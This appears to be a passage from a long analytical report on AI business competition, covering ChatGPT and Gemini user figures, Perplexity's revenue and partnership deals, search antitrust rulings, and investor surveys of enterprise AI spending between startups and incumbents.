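SpaceX bought Cursor partly because too few people were choosing SpaceX's own models, a problem OpenAI has not had. ChatGPT started in November 2022 as a website with no operating system, office suite or search engine behind it, and within months it was taking customers from Jasper. According to Sacra, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said on 2 November 2026 that 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

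ChatGPT is the strongest counterexample to the thesis that existing products will absorb AI capabilities as features. Google offers similar capabilities free inside products with billions of users, yet people still choose to open ChatGPT. But OpenAI trains its own models and has raised tens of billions of dollars, so its success may be a poor guide for startups that rent models. Perplexity, a San Francisco company founded in 2022 to sell AI search, is closer to a typical startup.

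### Counting by the week and by the month

On 11 August 2026, Google announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). MENA Startup Digest's *Google’s Gemini App Surpasses 1B Monthly Active Users* concluded that Gemini was now "on par" with ChatGPT, but OpenAI usually counts weekly users, while Google counts monthly users.

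Suppose 300 people use an assistant every day and another 700 open it once a month. It has 1,000 monthly users, but only about 460 people use it in a typical week. A rival with 600 users who all open it daily has 600 by either measure, so it would look smaller than the first assistant by monthly users and larger by weekly users.

Gemini's billion monthly users could mean as few as 230 million users a week, if everybody opened it once a month, or as many as a billion, if everybody opened it every week. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users also count as monthly users, so its monthly total is at least that high. ChatGPT is bigger, but the published figures don't show by how much.

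MENA Startup Digest gives the only figure in the same unit, 1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT in June 2026. That is probably too low, because ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February and, according to The Information, close to 1 billion in late July. If the June figure were right, more than nine in ten monthly users would have had to come back every week, which is unlikely for a free product that anybody can try once.

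| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | 90 million |
| March 2025 | | 350 million |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million | More than 650 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million | More than 750 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | 950 million |
| August 2026 | | More than 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | |

According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025), the two earliest Gemini figures come from court documents, and the count probably covers only the app, not Gemini in other Google products. The later figures come from the companies themselves, except the one for July, which comes from The Information.

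Growth rates are safer to compare than totals. Gemini grew by about 54% in the ten months to August 2026, while ChatGPT took thirteen months to grow by 50%. Google also reported that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users rose by less, so the typical user must be opening the app more often. OpenAI reached a billion weekly users seven months late, and CTV News cites American press reports that blamed stronger competition. Google seems to have slowed ChatGPT's growth but not stopped it.

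### Time, money and loyalty

OpenAI claims a much bigger lead in time spent than in users. When it had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, and also four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both can be true only if the next largest app accounts for nearly all the time people spend in other AI apps, so at least one of the figures must be imprecise. The comparison also leaves out time spent reading AI answers at the top of Google searches, though those answers may replace questions people would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

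More than 50 million people were paying for ChatGPT at that point, about one in eighteen of its weekly users. Google had 325 million subscribers at the start of 2026, according to its *Q4 earnings call*, but that total covers all its consumer services, led by YouTube Premium and Google One, which sells online storage. Google doesn't say how many of them pay for Gemini. That number may be hard to define because Google sells its better AI plans together with storage, whereas ChatGPT subscribers are paying specifically for an AI assistant.

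Many people use more than one AI assistant. In late 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people about the assistants they had used in the previous six months. Of 170 active users, 82.4% had used two or more and 52.9% three or more. The respondents came largely from Reddit forums about AI, so they are keener on AI than the general public, and six months is long enough to include assistants that people tried once and dropped. Samsung has claimed that nearly eight in ten users rely on more than two AI agents, according to Android Authority. That is well above the 52.9% among these enthusiasts, and Samsung made the claim while launching a phone with several agents on it.

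Awan and colleagues also asked who had changed their main assistant. Of the 21 people who had moved to Gemini, 18 came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had moved to Claude. That is to be expected, since ChatGPT was most people's first assistant. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who came to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit, but people who disliked ChatGPT may already have left.

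If most people use two or three assistants, Gemini can gain a hundred million users without ChatGPT losing any, at least until people have to choose which one to pay for.

### From the search box to the power button

Google reaches people, such as an Android user who wants to know how long it takes to renew a passport, at several points before they would think of opening an assistant.

1. She types the question into Chrome, Google's browser, which sends it to Google Search. Above the links she sees an AI Overview, a short answer that Google's model has written from web pages. Google introduced these in the United States in May 2024.
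2. She wants to know whether the wait is shorter if she applies in person. She can ask in AI Mode, a version of Search that works as a conversation. Google extended it worldwide in October 2025.
3. Later, away from the browser, she holds down the phone's power button or says "Hey Google", and on most recent Android phones Gemini answers.
4. At her desk, she opens the application form in Chrome and clicks a Gemini button that lets the assistant read the page she is on.

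A person searching on Google can use AI Overviews and AI Mode without downloading anything, opening an account or paying. An office worker also gets Gemini in Docs and Gmail. AI Overviews and AI Mode are features in the sense used here, whereas the Gemini app is a standalone product that Google promotes with the same defaults.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users by July 2026, nine months after its worldwide launch. ChatGPT took about three and a half years to reach a billion by any measure. Because users have to choose AI Mode, the figure is more meaningful than a count of people who saw an AI Overview would be, but it includes people who tapped it only once in a month.

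Pichai also said that the AI features were increasing total searches and that they sent billions of clicks a week to websites. Both statements could be true even if websites get fewer clicks per search than before. He added that AI Mode's answers now cost less to produce than at any time since its launch. Like OpenAI, Google pays for inference on every answer, but it has a search advertising business to cover the cost. PYMNTS's *Perplexity CEO Cheers OpenAI/Anthropic Listings, Plans 2028 IPO* reported in June that OpenAI was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026.

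Yet Google had nearly all this distribution in 2022, and it did not help for some time. The first AI Overviews came eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. The Gemini app, launched as Bard in March 2023, still had only 90 million monthly users in October 2024, although billions of people used Android. One surge came from a better product, the image-editing model Nano Banana, which Google credited with bringing in 23 million new users in September 2025. In Rampell's terms, OpenAI got its distribution before Google got the innovation, and by the time Google had both, hundreds of millions of people were in the habit of asking ChatGPT.

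### Perplexity sells search, then something else

Perplexity had no such head start, and its first product relied on other companies for both search and the language model. It searched Microsoft's Bing for a user's question, gave the top results to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and showed the model's answer with links to the source pages. This avoided a serious weakness of the early ChatGPT, which had no information about recent events and couldn't show where a statement came from.

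Google and OpenAI both later added web answers with links. *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (Asplund, 2026) lists four things Perplexity did early: search with citations in 2022, shopping and advertisements in 2024, and an AI browser, Comet, in 2025. Bigger companies usually eroded the advantage within six to twelve months, but OpenAI took only three months with the browser.

Perplexity's revenue has grown very fast all the same.

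| Date | Annualized revenue | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $7 million | Sacra's estimate |
| End of 2024 | $63 million | Sacra's estimate |
| End of 2025 | $232 million | Sacra's estimate |
| April 2026 | $500 million | Sacra's estimate |
| August 2026 | More than $750 million | Press reports |
| November 2026 | Just over $1 billion | The chief executive, Aravind Srinivas |

The estimates up to 2025 come from Sacra's *Perplexity*, and Srinivas's figure comes from Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a Chinese newswire item. Perplexity is one of the few companies in these cases that beat its own forecast. While raising money at a $9 billion valuation in late 2024, it told investors to expect annualized revenue of $127 million at the end of 2025 and $656 million at the end of 2026, according to The Information.

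But search does not seem to have produced most of the recent growth. Asplund puts monthly growth at less than 10% in the second half of 2025. In February 2026 Perplexity launched Computer, an agent that carries out tasks such as shopping or sending emails, and revenue jumped by 50% in March. Perplexity also capped its $20 plan, which had offered unlimited searches, at 200 searches a day and 20 longer research reports a month. That pushed heavy users towards the $200 plan, which includes a monthly allowance of Computer credits, and users can buy more. Neither Perplexity nor Sacra splits revenue between search and agents, so some of the jump may have come from existing search customers paying more.

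Around the same time, Perplexity gave up on advertising, saying that ads would make people trust its answers less. Asplund points to scale, since Perplexity has about 100 million monthly users and Google Search about 4 billion. Meanwhile, OpenAI's advertising pilot in ChatGPT reached $100 million in annualized revenue in less than six weeks. A company with a billion users can make money from those who will never subscribe. Perplexity has to concentrate on people who will pay a lot, mostly professionals.

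Perplexity's costs are also high. It now offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others, partly through a three-year, $750 million contract with Microsoft signed in January 2026. That is $250 million a year, more than Perplexity's annualized revenue when it signed. At $1 billion in annualized revenue, the contract takes a quarter of revenue, which is bearable, but Perplexity has other model expenses. Like Cursor before its sale, Perplexity presents its neutrality among models as an advantage, since it can switch to whichever company has made the latest advance. Srinivas has said OpenAI and Anthropic are in trouble if either goes six months without a visible advance.

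Investors valued Perplexity at $520 million in January 2024 and $20 billion in September 2025. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia was discussing an investment, having earlier considered licensing Perplexity's technology or hiring its staff. The round was still unconfirmed at the end of October, according to Airefs. In June, Srinivas still planned to list the company's shares in 2028, according to *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file* (Dina, 2026). By November he thought 2027 was possible, according to *Srinivas* (Dobler, 2026).

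### Buying a place on other companies' screens

Perplexity knew that it lacked distribution and tried hard to buy some. Its deals had mixed results.

The Indian phone company Airtel offered all 360 million of its customers a free year of Perplexity's $20 plan from July 2025. According to Sacra, monthly users in India rose from about 2.6 million in the first half of 2025 to 22 million that October, and were still at nearly 14 million in July 2026. The July figure is weak evidence of retention. People could claim the free year until January 2026, so most of those still using Perplexity in July had not yet had to pay. Revenue from Indian app subscriptions was roughly 60% higher between February and mid-August 2026 than while the offer was open, but the first free years ended only in July, and the figure doesn't separate people who chose to pay from those whose plans renewed automatically.

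Motorola has installed Perplexity on its phones since 2025 and uses it for search within its own assistant, Moto AI, according to heise's *Samsung Galaxy S26*. In February 2026 Samsung promised that Galaxy S26 owners would be able to summon Perplexity by saying "Hey, Plex" and that it would work inside some of Samsung's own apps. Android Authority's *'Hey Plex' mysteriously disappears from Galaxy S26 series* (2026) found in March that the app did not come installed and that the wake phrase had stopped working for some owners after an update. Samsung had also taken down its announcement, and described the change as "part of Samsung’s ongoing product refinement process".

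Samsung's *Perplexity app functionality issues on Galaxy phone* now lists voice wake-up and links to other apps as available for Gemini and Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. Owners can open Perplexity by swiping up and tapping its icon, as they can with any app, so for now the partnership gives Perplexity little that it didn't already have.

The Snapchat deal was the largest and ended worst. In November 2025 Perplexity agreed to pay Snap $400 million in cash and shares over a year for a place in Snapchat's chat screen, according to Quartz (2026). The price was about 1.7 times Perplexity's annualized revenue at the end of that year. The companies tested the feature, could not agree on a wider launch and ended the deal in early 2026. Engadget's *Snap's $400 million deal with Perplexity is dead* quotes a Perplexity spokesperson as saying it was "not the right fit".

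Perplexity launched its own browser, Comet, in July 2025 in an attempt to stop depending on such deals. It built Comet on Chromium, the open-source core of Chrome, much as Cursor had built its editor on the core of VS Code. Comet users type their questions into Perplexity instead of Google, and an assistant in the sidebar can read the page and act on it. In August 2025 Perplexity also offered $34.5 billion for Chrome itself, nearly twice Perplexity's own valuation. Cursor's approach worked because programmers switched editors for a noticeably better one, but most people have no strong feelings about their browser, and Google added a Gemini button to Chrome two months after Comet launched.

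### Courts, WhatsApp and Amazon

Perplexity made its offer for Chrome when Google might have been forced to sell it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in a US government case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and other companies to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department wanted him to order the sale of Chrome. In September 2025 Mehta refused, and he let Google keep paying for defaults. But he banned exclusive deals for Search and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He later limited default contracts to one year.

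The ban on exclusive deals may matter most for an AI startup, because a phone maker can take Google's money and still install a rival assistant. But the Galaxy S26 shows how little this guarantees, since Samsung can give Perplexity the wake phrase and later take it away.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the Justice Department and the states that sued with it asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October, Google asked the same court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it had won by competing on merit (MediaPost's *Google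 Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). They jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December.

They are also still arguing before the trial court about what Mehta's order requires. Google says the enforcers' proposals go further than he intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. More than two years after the monopoly ruling, the rules for default placement are still provisional. ChatGPT and Gemini have each added hundreds of millions of users since the ruling.

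ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot also reached users through WhatsApp, using the interface that its owner, Meta, provides for businesses. In October 2025 Meta changed the interface's terms to exclude general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, while keeping its own assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp. Meta said the interface was for businesses serving their customers and that chatbots were straining it.

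Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case that month. In March 2026 Meta said it would admit rival chatbots in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. Rivals are better off paying a fee than being excluded, but Meta AI does not have to pay it, so they are in much the same position as the note-taking startup in the earlier example. In September Meta launched a personal agent in the United States called Muse, which people can use from inside WhatsApp to book travel, send email or shop (Olson, 2026, *AI is killing the app economy and building its successor*).

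Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises a newer question about what an assistant may do once people have chosen it. Amazon sued in November 2025 because Comet's agent shopped on its site using customers' accounts without identifying itself. A federal judge blocked the agent from Amazon, and an appeals court then paused the order while it considers Perplexity's appeal, according to Sacra. Amazon says automated agents must identify themselves and follow the site's rules, while Perplexity says its agent has the permissions of the customer who sent it. If Amazon wins, every large website would be able to decide which assistants can act there, and the companies with the most to offer in return would get the best terms for their assistants. ChatGPT's size would help it negotiate.

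### Could OpenAI go the way of Netscape?

Netscape's Navigator was the browser most people used in the mid-1990s. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and Internet Explorer had overtaken Navigator by the end of 1998. AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November of that year. Several commentators have compared ChatGPT to Navigator, including Ben-Zur (2026) in *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape*.

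The parallel is fairly close. Both companies made a new technology popular and had most of its early users. Neither owned the operating system people used its product on. Each faced a richer company that could give away a similar product, preinstall it and pay for it out of another business. Internet Explorer did not need to be much better than Navigator for most people to stop installing Navigator.

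OpenAI has some advantages that Netscape lacked. Getting Navigator in 1998 could mean a long download over a telephone line, whereas ChatGPT opens in seconds on a phone. Internet Explorer took a little over three years to overtake Navigator. Gemini, counting from Bard, has had longer than that and is still behind. Courts have also restricted Google's contracts while the contest continues, whereas the US government's case against Microsoft came to trial only when Navigator had nearly lost.

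Another difference from Microsoft's contest with Netscape helps Google. Microsoft took away Netscape's income by giving away Internet Explorer, which cost almost nothing per copy to supply. OpenAI also has to pay for the computing behind every free answer, and it can do so only while investors or paying customers cover the loss.

OpenAI's supporters reply that it is becoming a platform itself. In October 2025 it opened ChatGPT to outside apps and gave developers tools to build them (OpenAI, 2025). Users can now design slides with Canva or order groceries through Instacart without leaving the conversation. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was about to rebuild ChatGPT as a single app combining the assistant with its coding agent Codex, image generation and other companies' services. Wheatley (2026) summarizes the report and considers the plan mainly a change in packaging,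 meant to lead free users towards paid products. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core product teams, describes the aim as a personal agent that helps people "across everything in your life".

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because Netscape was becoming a platform too. Developers could write programs that ran in Navigator on any computer, which would have made Windows less important, and the judge in the government's case found that Microsoft set out to defeat Navigator for this reason. Google has the same motive to act against a ChatGPT that people use instead of a search engine. So being a platform protects OpenAI only if outside apps make ChatGPT hard to leave before Google's defaults draw its users away.

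It is too early to tell whether outside apps will keep users in ChatGPT. When Awan and colleagues did their survey, those apps had only just arrived, and respondents switched easily between assistants. If the same survey in 2027 found that people with several connected apps were much less likely to change their main assistant, OpenAI would have a way to keep users that Netscape never had. Better evidence would be outside companies making a substantial share of their sales through ChatGPT. Instacart, for example, would then have a reason to keep its app there, and users would lose something by leaving.

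Startups have less reason to hope that OpenAI succeeds as a platform. Olson reports that at least one in six companies in a recent Y Combinator class is building tools to help assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do particular jobs, for instance by giving an agent a temporary card number to shop with. These startups depend on the assistants' owners much as app developers depended on Apple. Balfour says OpenAI is at the stage where a platform welcomes outsiders.

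### What separates ChatGPT from Perplexity

Perplexity was not worse at search than ChatGPT. It gave cited answers well before ChatGPT could search the web, and its billion dollars in annualized revenue is more than Grammarly or Otter ever reached. Owning a model explains part of the difference between the two companies, because OpenAI doesn't pay a competitor's profit margin on each answer. It can't be the main part, because owning a model did not bring customers to xAI.

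ChatGPT's main advantage is that people go to it by name. OpenAI reached its first several hundred million users without a deal with Samsung or Snap, and most of them would still open the app if Samsung took away its wake phrase. Perplexity had to ask other companies for access to users, and those companies could withdraw it. Perplexity also offered only web answers, so its users had a reason to open ChatGPT for help with a cover letter or a spreadsheet, while ChatGPT users could get web answers without leaving once OpenAI added them. OpenAI says the use of search in ChatGPT nearly tripled in a year, and some of those searches would surely have gone to Perplexity otherwise.

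ChatGPT is evidence against the claim that a platform's distribution always wins, but it is also one of the products that absorbed AI search. Perplexity's revenue reflects how quickly it moved into agents, where it again competes with OpenAI and Google and pays to use other companies' models. According to Asplund, Perplexity is betting that agents favour a company that can use a different maker's model for each step of a task, which OpenAI and Google have little reason to do. By his count, Perplexity's earlier leads usually lasted six to twelve months, and Computer, its agent product, is now in its tenth month.

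## How AI spending divides between startups and incumbents

Six markets are too few to show how often startups win, and companies such as Cursor and Jasper are well known partly because their stories were dramatic. Two venture capital firms have tried to measure business spending on AI across the whole market, and their results seem contradictory. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures estimated that startups received 63% of spending on AI applications. Seven weeks later Andreessen Horowitz reported that 65% of large companies preferred to buy from incumbents.

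### The two surveys

Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimated that businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, and that startups' share of this spending rose from 36% in 2024 to 63%. They used a survey of 495 American decision-makers, all at companies already using AI tools, which a research firm ran in November 2025. They also modeled the market by estimating each supplier's revenue from public information and press reports, and classing each supplier as a startup or an incumbent.

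Startups' share of AI spending was 71% in product and engineering, 78% in sales, and 91% in finance and operations, where total spending was still small. In sales, startups such as Clay research prospects on the open web, outside the customer database that Salesforce controls. In finance, the need for accuracy slows incumbents such as Intuit. Incumbents did better in IT and data science, where reliability and connections to existing systems matter more.

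The other survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), was written for Andreessen Horowitz. It covers 100 executives at some of the world's largest companies, more than half of which have over 10,000 employees. An outside firm picked them from its own database, not at random, and according to the survey's notes they may be further ahead with AI than most. Of the executives, 65% said they preferred an incumbent's product when one was available, citing trust, integration and simpler purchasing. Microsoft 365 Copilot led in chat, although ChatGPT had narrowed the gap, and GitHub Copilot led in coding.

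Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz both profit when startups do well, and each owns part of the model maker that its report ranks first. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the legal AI startup Legora and the dictation app Wispr Flow, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. In Menlo's report, Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model APIs and OpenAI 27%. In Andreessen Horowitz's, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Part of the difference may be real, because Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, which buy a lot of Anthropic's models. They left these startups out only as customers, so the omission doesn't explain GitHub Copilot's lead among coding tools.

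The preference for incumbents that Andreessen Horowitz reports is more believable because it runs against the firm's interest. Menlo's 63% figure favors Menlo's own interest, so the method behind it needs a closer look.

### Companies and dollars

The two headline numbers differ because Wang and colleagues counted companies, while Tully and colleagues added up dollars. Suppose 100 companies each buy one coding tool. If 65 of them spend $100,000 each on the incumbent's tool and the other 35 spend $300,000 each on a startup's, the incumbent has 65% of the customers, but startups get 62% of the money.

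In Menlo's 2026 survey, the average company spent 4.7 times as much on AI as the year before, but the median company spent only 2.2 times as much, according to Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026). A fairly small group of heavy spenders therefore accounts for much of the growth.

Executives also don't choose all the software their companies pay for, so a company whose executives prefer Microsoft may still spend heavily on tools its programmers chose from other vendors. Tully and colleagues found that 27% of spending on AI applications begins with individual users who try a product before their employer buys it, compared with 7% for other software. The AI share could be close to 40% if it included employees who pay for tools such as ChatGPT themselves. Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies.

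Preferences can also change once people have tried both products. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, software developers' scores for willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell 48 points after they used Cursor. The 65% also applies only when an incumbent's product is available, and a company that prefers incumbents will still buy from a startup if no incumbent sells what it needs.

### What the 63% leaves out

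Menlo's total excludes AI features built into existing software, such as Intuit Assist, the assistant inside Intuit's accounting and tax programs. The total includes Microsoft Copilot, which many businesses buy as a separate add-on.

So Menlo's data leave out the most successful kind of absorption. Before January 2025, a company with 1,000 Google Workspace seats and 100 Gemini add-ons at $20 paid Google $2,000 a month for AI, which Menlo would count as incumbent revenue. Google then replaced the add-on with a $2 price rise on every seat. The company still paid $2,000 a month more than it would have without AI, and all 1,000 employees had the assistant instead of 100, but under Menlo's rules Google's AI revenue from that company would be zero.

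The startup's losses also don't show up in its share of spending. In the note-taking example, the suite's free version cut the startup's revenue by 80%. Because the free version has no revenue of its own, the startup would still have 100% of measured spending on note-taking tools. The startup share can therefore rise even if startups lose most of their income to built-in features, although in 2025 total spending was growing much too fast for that to be the main explanation.

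Nobody knows how much spending the exclusion leaves out. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four totals published for 2025, which range from Menlo's $37 billion for all business spending on generative AI to the research firm Gartner's $1.478 trillion for AI of every kind. Because the definitions differ so much, a share of one total is little help in estimating a share of another.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic startups?

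Tully and colleagues don't say whether they counted OpenAI and Anthropic as startups, but judging by their figures, they almost certainly did. Of $19.2 billion in application spending (the total before rounding), $7.2 billion went to general assistants, led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. That leaves $12.0 billion for everything else. The startups' 63% share comes to $12.1 billion. If that share excluded ChatGPT and Claude, other startups would have needed practically all the spending outside general assistants, yet incumbents took 29% of product and engineering spending alone.

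We can estimate how much OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to startup revenue. If incumbents took 29% of the whole $12.0 billion, as they did in product and engineering, startups would have earned about $8.5 billion of it. The other $3.6 billion of startup revenue would then have come from general assistants, mostly ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools add roughly $1 billion, which would bring the two companies' total to about $4.6 billion.

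| Treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic | Other startups | OpenAI and Anthropic | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as startups, as Menlo appears to do | 63% together | | 37% |
| Counted separately | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| Left out of the market | 51% | | 49% |

If incumbents' share outside general assistants was 20%, other startups had about 45% of the market, and if it was 40%, they had about 32%. Startups that rent their models, the typical kind in this debate, therefore had roughly the same share as incumbents in 2025. That is impressive for companies that mostly didn't exist five years earlier, but it is well short of earning two dollars for every dollar incumbents earned.

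### A year later

Menlo's next edition came out in November 2026. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for it that September, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts annualized spending on AI applications at $77.3 billion, about four times the 2025 figure.

Coding is the largest category, at $34.0 billion. Menlo attributes 96% of that to "AI-native" companies, meaning those built around AI. The term must include model makers as well as startups, because Claude Code and Codex account for $24.0 billion of the total. Incumbents have about $1.4 billion, and everyone else shares about $8.6 billion, or 25%. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) lists Cursor among the "independent" coding companies, but SpaceX had bought it by September. Without Cursor's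 $2.6 billion to $4 billion in annualized revenue, startups with no model maker behind them may have had as little as 14% of the market.

Those startups were still growing. Spending on coding tools other than Claude Code and Codex grew 2.9-fold in a year, to about $10 billion. But those tools' share of the market fell from more than three-quarters to 29%, because spending on the model makers' two tools grew 24-fold.

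General assistants also favored the model makers. Of the $25.0 billion spent on them, only $9.5 billion went to products that the model makers don't own. The other $15.5 billion, plus the model makers' $24.0 billion in coding, comes to $39.5 billion, or 51% of all application spending. Some of that may have gone to Google, which is also an incumbent. On the estimate above, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 24% in 2025. Dividing spending only between startups and incumbents hides this shift, the largest in Menlo's data.

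Outside those two categories, incumbents are doing well. Menlo puts their share of AI spending at 91% in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, all higher than in 2025. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that incumbents held or gained share in nearly half of the categories Menlo tracks. IT and human resources departments spend little on AI ($1.6 billion and $0.9 billion), so they barely affect the overall share. A startup selling to HR departments may therefore face incumbents that already have most of the market, even if newspapers report that AI-native companies are winning.

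Menlo also asked companies where the extra money for AI came from. New budgets supplied 55% of it and existing software budgets 22%. Of those 22 points, 13 went to incumbents that converted customers' ordinary licences into AI products, and nine, worth $12.6 billion, went to AI-native companies. Incumbents therefore kept about 59% of the AI money that came from software budgets, which is the closest Menlo comes to measuring absorption. Jason Lemkin, who wrote SaaStr's summary and invests in software startups, says he now backs companies selling AI agents only if they can win money from outside the software budget. Most of the growth in AI spending has come from outside that budget, which helps explain how startups and incumbents could both grow so fast.

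### Contracts and logins

Vertice, which published *The AI Market Intelligence Index* (2026), has less at stake than the publishers of the two investor reports. It helps companies negotiate software purchases, so it gains from customers' worries about overspending but has no obvious stake in whether startups or incumbents win. Drawing on more than 250,000 software contracts, Vertice found that 55% of companies pay for at least one standalone AI product, but only 43% of Vertice's largest customers do. Spending on such products tripled in twelve months. Startups are therefore growing fast and the biggest buyers are more cautious, as the two investor reports would suggest.

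Vertice's data can't show startups' share of AI spending, because its contracts for incumbents' AI include the price of the whole suite. It counts everything a customer pays Microsoft, for example, while Menlo leaves out AI features included in a product's price. Payment-card records would have the same problem, since they show a payment to Anthropic but not how much of a payment to Google was for Gemini. Official business surveys usually cover whether a company uses AI, but not whom it pays.

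The contracts do show how individual startups are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than twice as many customers as Cursor, which is third among standalone products. Grammarly is fourth. Granola rose six places in six months to ninth, while Jasper dropped eleven to 23rd, and Otter is not in the top 25. Jasper may not have lost customers, since newer products could have overtaken it, but its lower rank fits the other evidence on Jasper better than the company's announcements do.

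Customers also sign shorter contracts for standalone AI products, averaging 15 months, compared with 22 months for established products with AI added. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* found in 2026 that 36% of the largest companies, and 49% of smaller ones, might replace a main AI platform within a year. Startups may therefore lose revenue more easily than incumbents, a risk that a single year's market share doesn't show.

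Okta, which sells software for logging in to workplace applications, analysed logins at more than 20,000 organizations from June 2022 to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each added more new business accounts than any incumbent after agents took off in 2025. But Anthropic, the largest of the three, had less than half as many accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. The comparison favours Microsoft because Okta seems to count the whole suite, so someone who logs in only to read email would count as a user. However, Microsoft also sells login software, and companies that use only that software wouldn't appear in Okta's data.

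Okta also sorts companies by growth, calling a product "AI native" if its accounts more than quadrupled over the four years. Its finding that AI-native products grow faster than incumbents is therefore partly true by definition. The figures for accounts and users don't depend on this classification and are more useful.

### How to settle it

A better measurement would count four kinds of spending separately: startups that rent their models, model makers' own applications, AI that incumbents sell as an add-on, and AI included in the price of a suite. Spending on AI included in a suite is the hardest to value, but price changes can be used to estimate it. Google's $2 price increase, for example, is roughly what Business Standard customers paid for Gemini.

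Even exact spending shares wouldn't show whether built-in features take customers from startups, because a startup can lose share by growing more slowly than Anthropic. Vertice or another company with data on thousands of software contracts could test this directly. From January 2025, Google's standard business plan included AI meeting notes, while most Microsoft 365 customers still had to pay extra for them. Among companies in each group that were already paying for Otter or another separate notetaker, a researcher could compare spending on it over the next two years.

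Suppose spending on separate notetakers fell from $100 to $60 per company among Google's customers and from $100 to $90 among Microsoft's. The built-in notes would then account for about $30 of the $40 drop among Google's customers, provided spending in the two groups had followed the same trend before 2025. Google's customers tend to be smaller and younger companies, so the researcher would need to check that earlier trend and compare companies of similar size. If spending changed similarly in both groups, free notes would have done startups little harm, whatever their market share.

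## What being a feature does to a startup's finances and exit

A startup can hold its share of a growing market and still lose money on its customers, as Cursor did before its sale. Whether it is viable also depends on how it raised money. Suppose three startups sell the same document summarizer, and each one's revenue settles at $4 million a year after the office suites add their own versions.

- The venture-scale startup raised $30 million by selling 30% of itself. Venture investors lose money on most startups and rely on a few successes to pay for the rest. If one investment in ten succeeds, it has to return ten times its cost before the investors break even. This startup would need to be worth about $1 billion, which $4 million in revenue won't support.
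- The self-supporting startup took no outside money. It has ten employees, earns its two founders $1 million a year in profit and can carry on for as long as its customers stay.
- The startup built for sale raised $2 million for a fifth of the company. If a larger company buys it for $15 million, the investors get $3 million and the founders $12 million. If no buyer appears before the money runs out, they all get nothing.

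The same feature can therefore fail as a venture investment and still provide a good living or a profitable sale. Raising a lot of money makes the last two outcomes harder. Investors are usually entitled to their money back before founders receive anything, so the founders of a startup that raised $60 million and sells for $40 million may get nothing. A price that would give a good return to the backers of Copy.ai, which raised about $14 million, could mean a heavy loss for the investors who valued Jasper at $1.5 billion.

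The standard for venture funding has also risen. According to *What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps* (Moore and Andrusko, 2025), reaching $1 million in annualized revenue within twelve months used to distinguish the best startups selling to businesses. Lovable, whose software builds apps from written descriptions, reached $50 million in six months. Gamma, which makes presentations, reached $50 million after raising less than $25 million, so its founders had more options than Jasper's did.

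### What a subscriber is worth

Inference costs give AI products lower gross margins than ordinary software. Tunguz's *Is Your Margin My Opportunity in Software?* (2026) puts the average gross margin of 69 listed software companies at 76%. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) puts the average for those products at 45% in 2025 and projects 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. Applications had below-average margins of 33% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, according to an earlier ICONIQ survey covered in Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data*.

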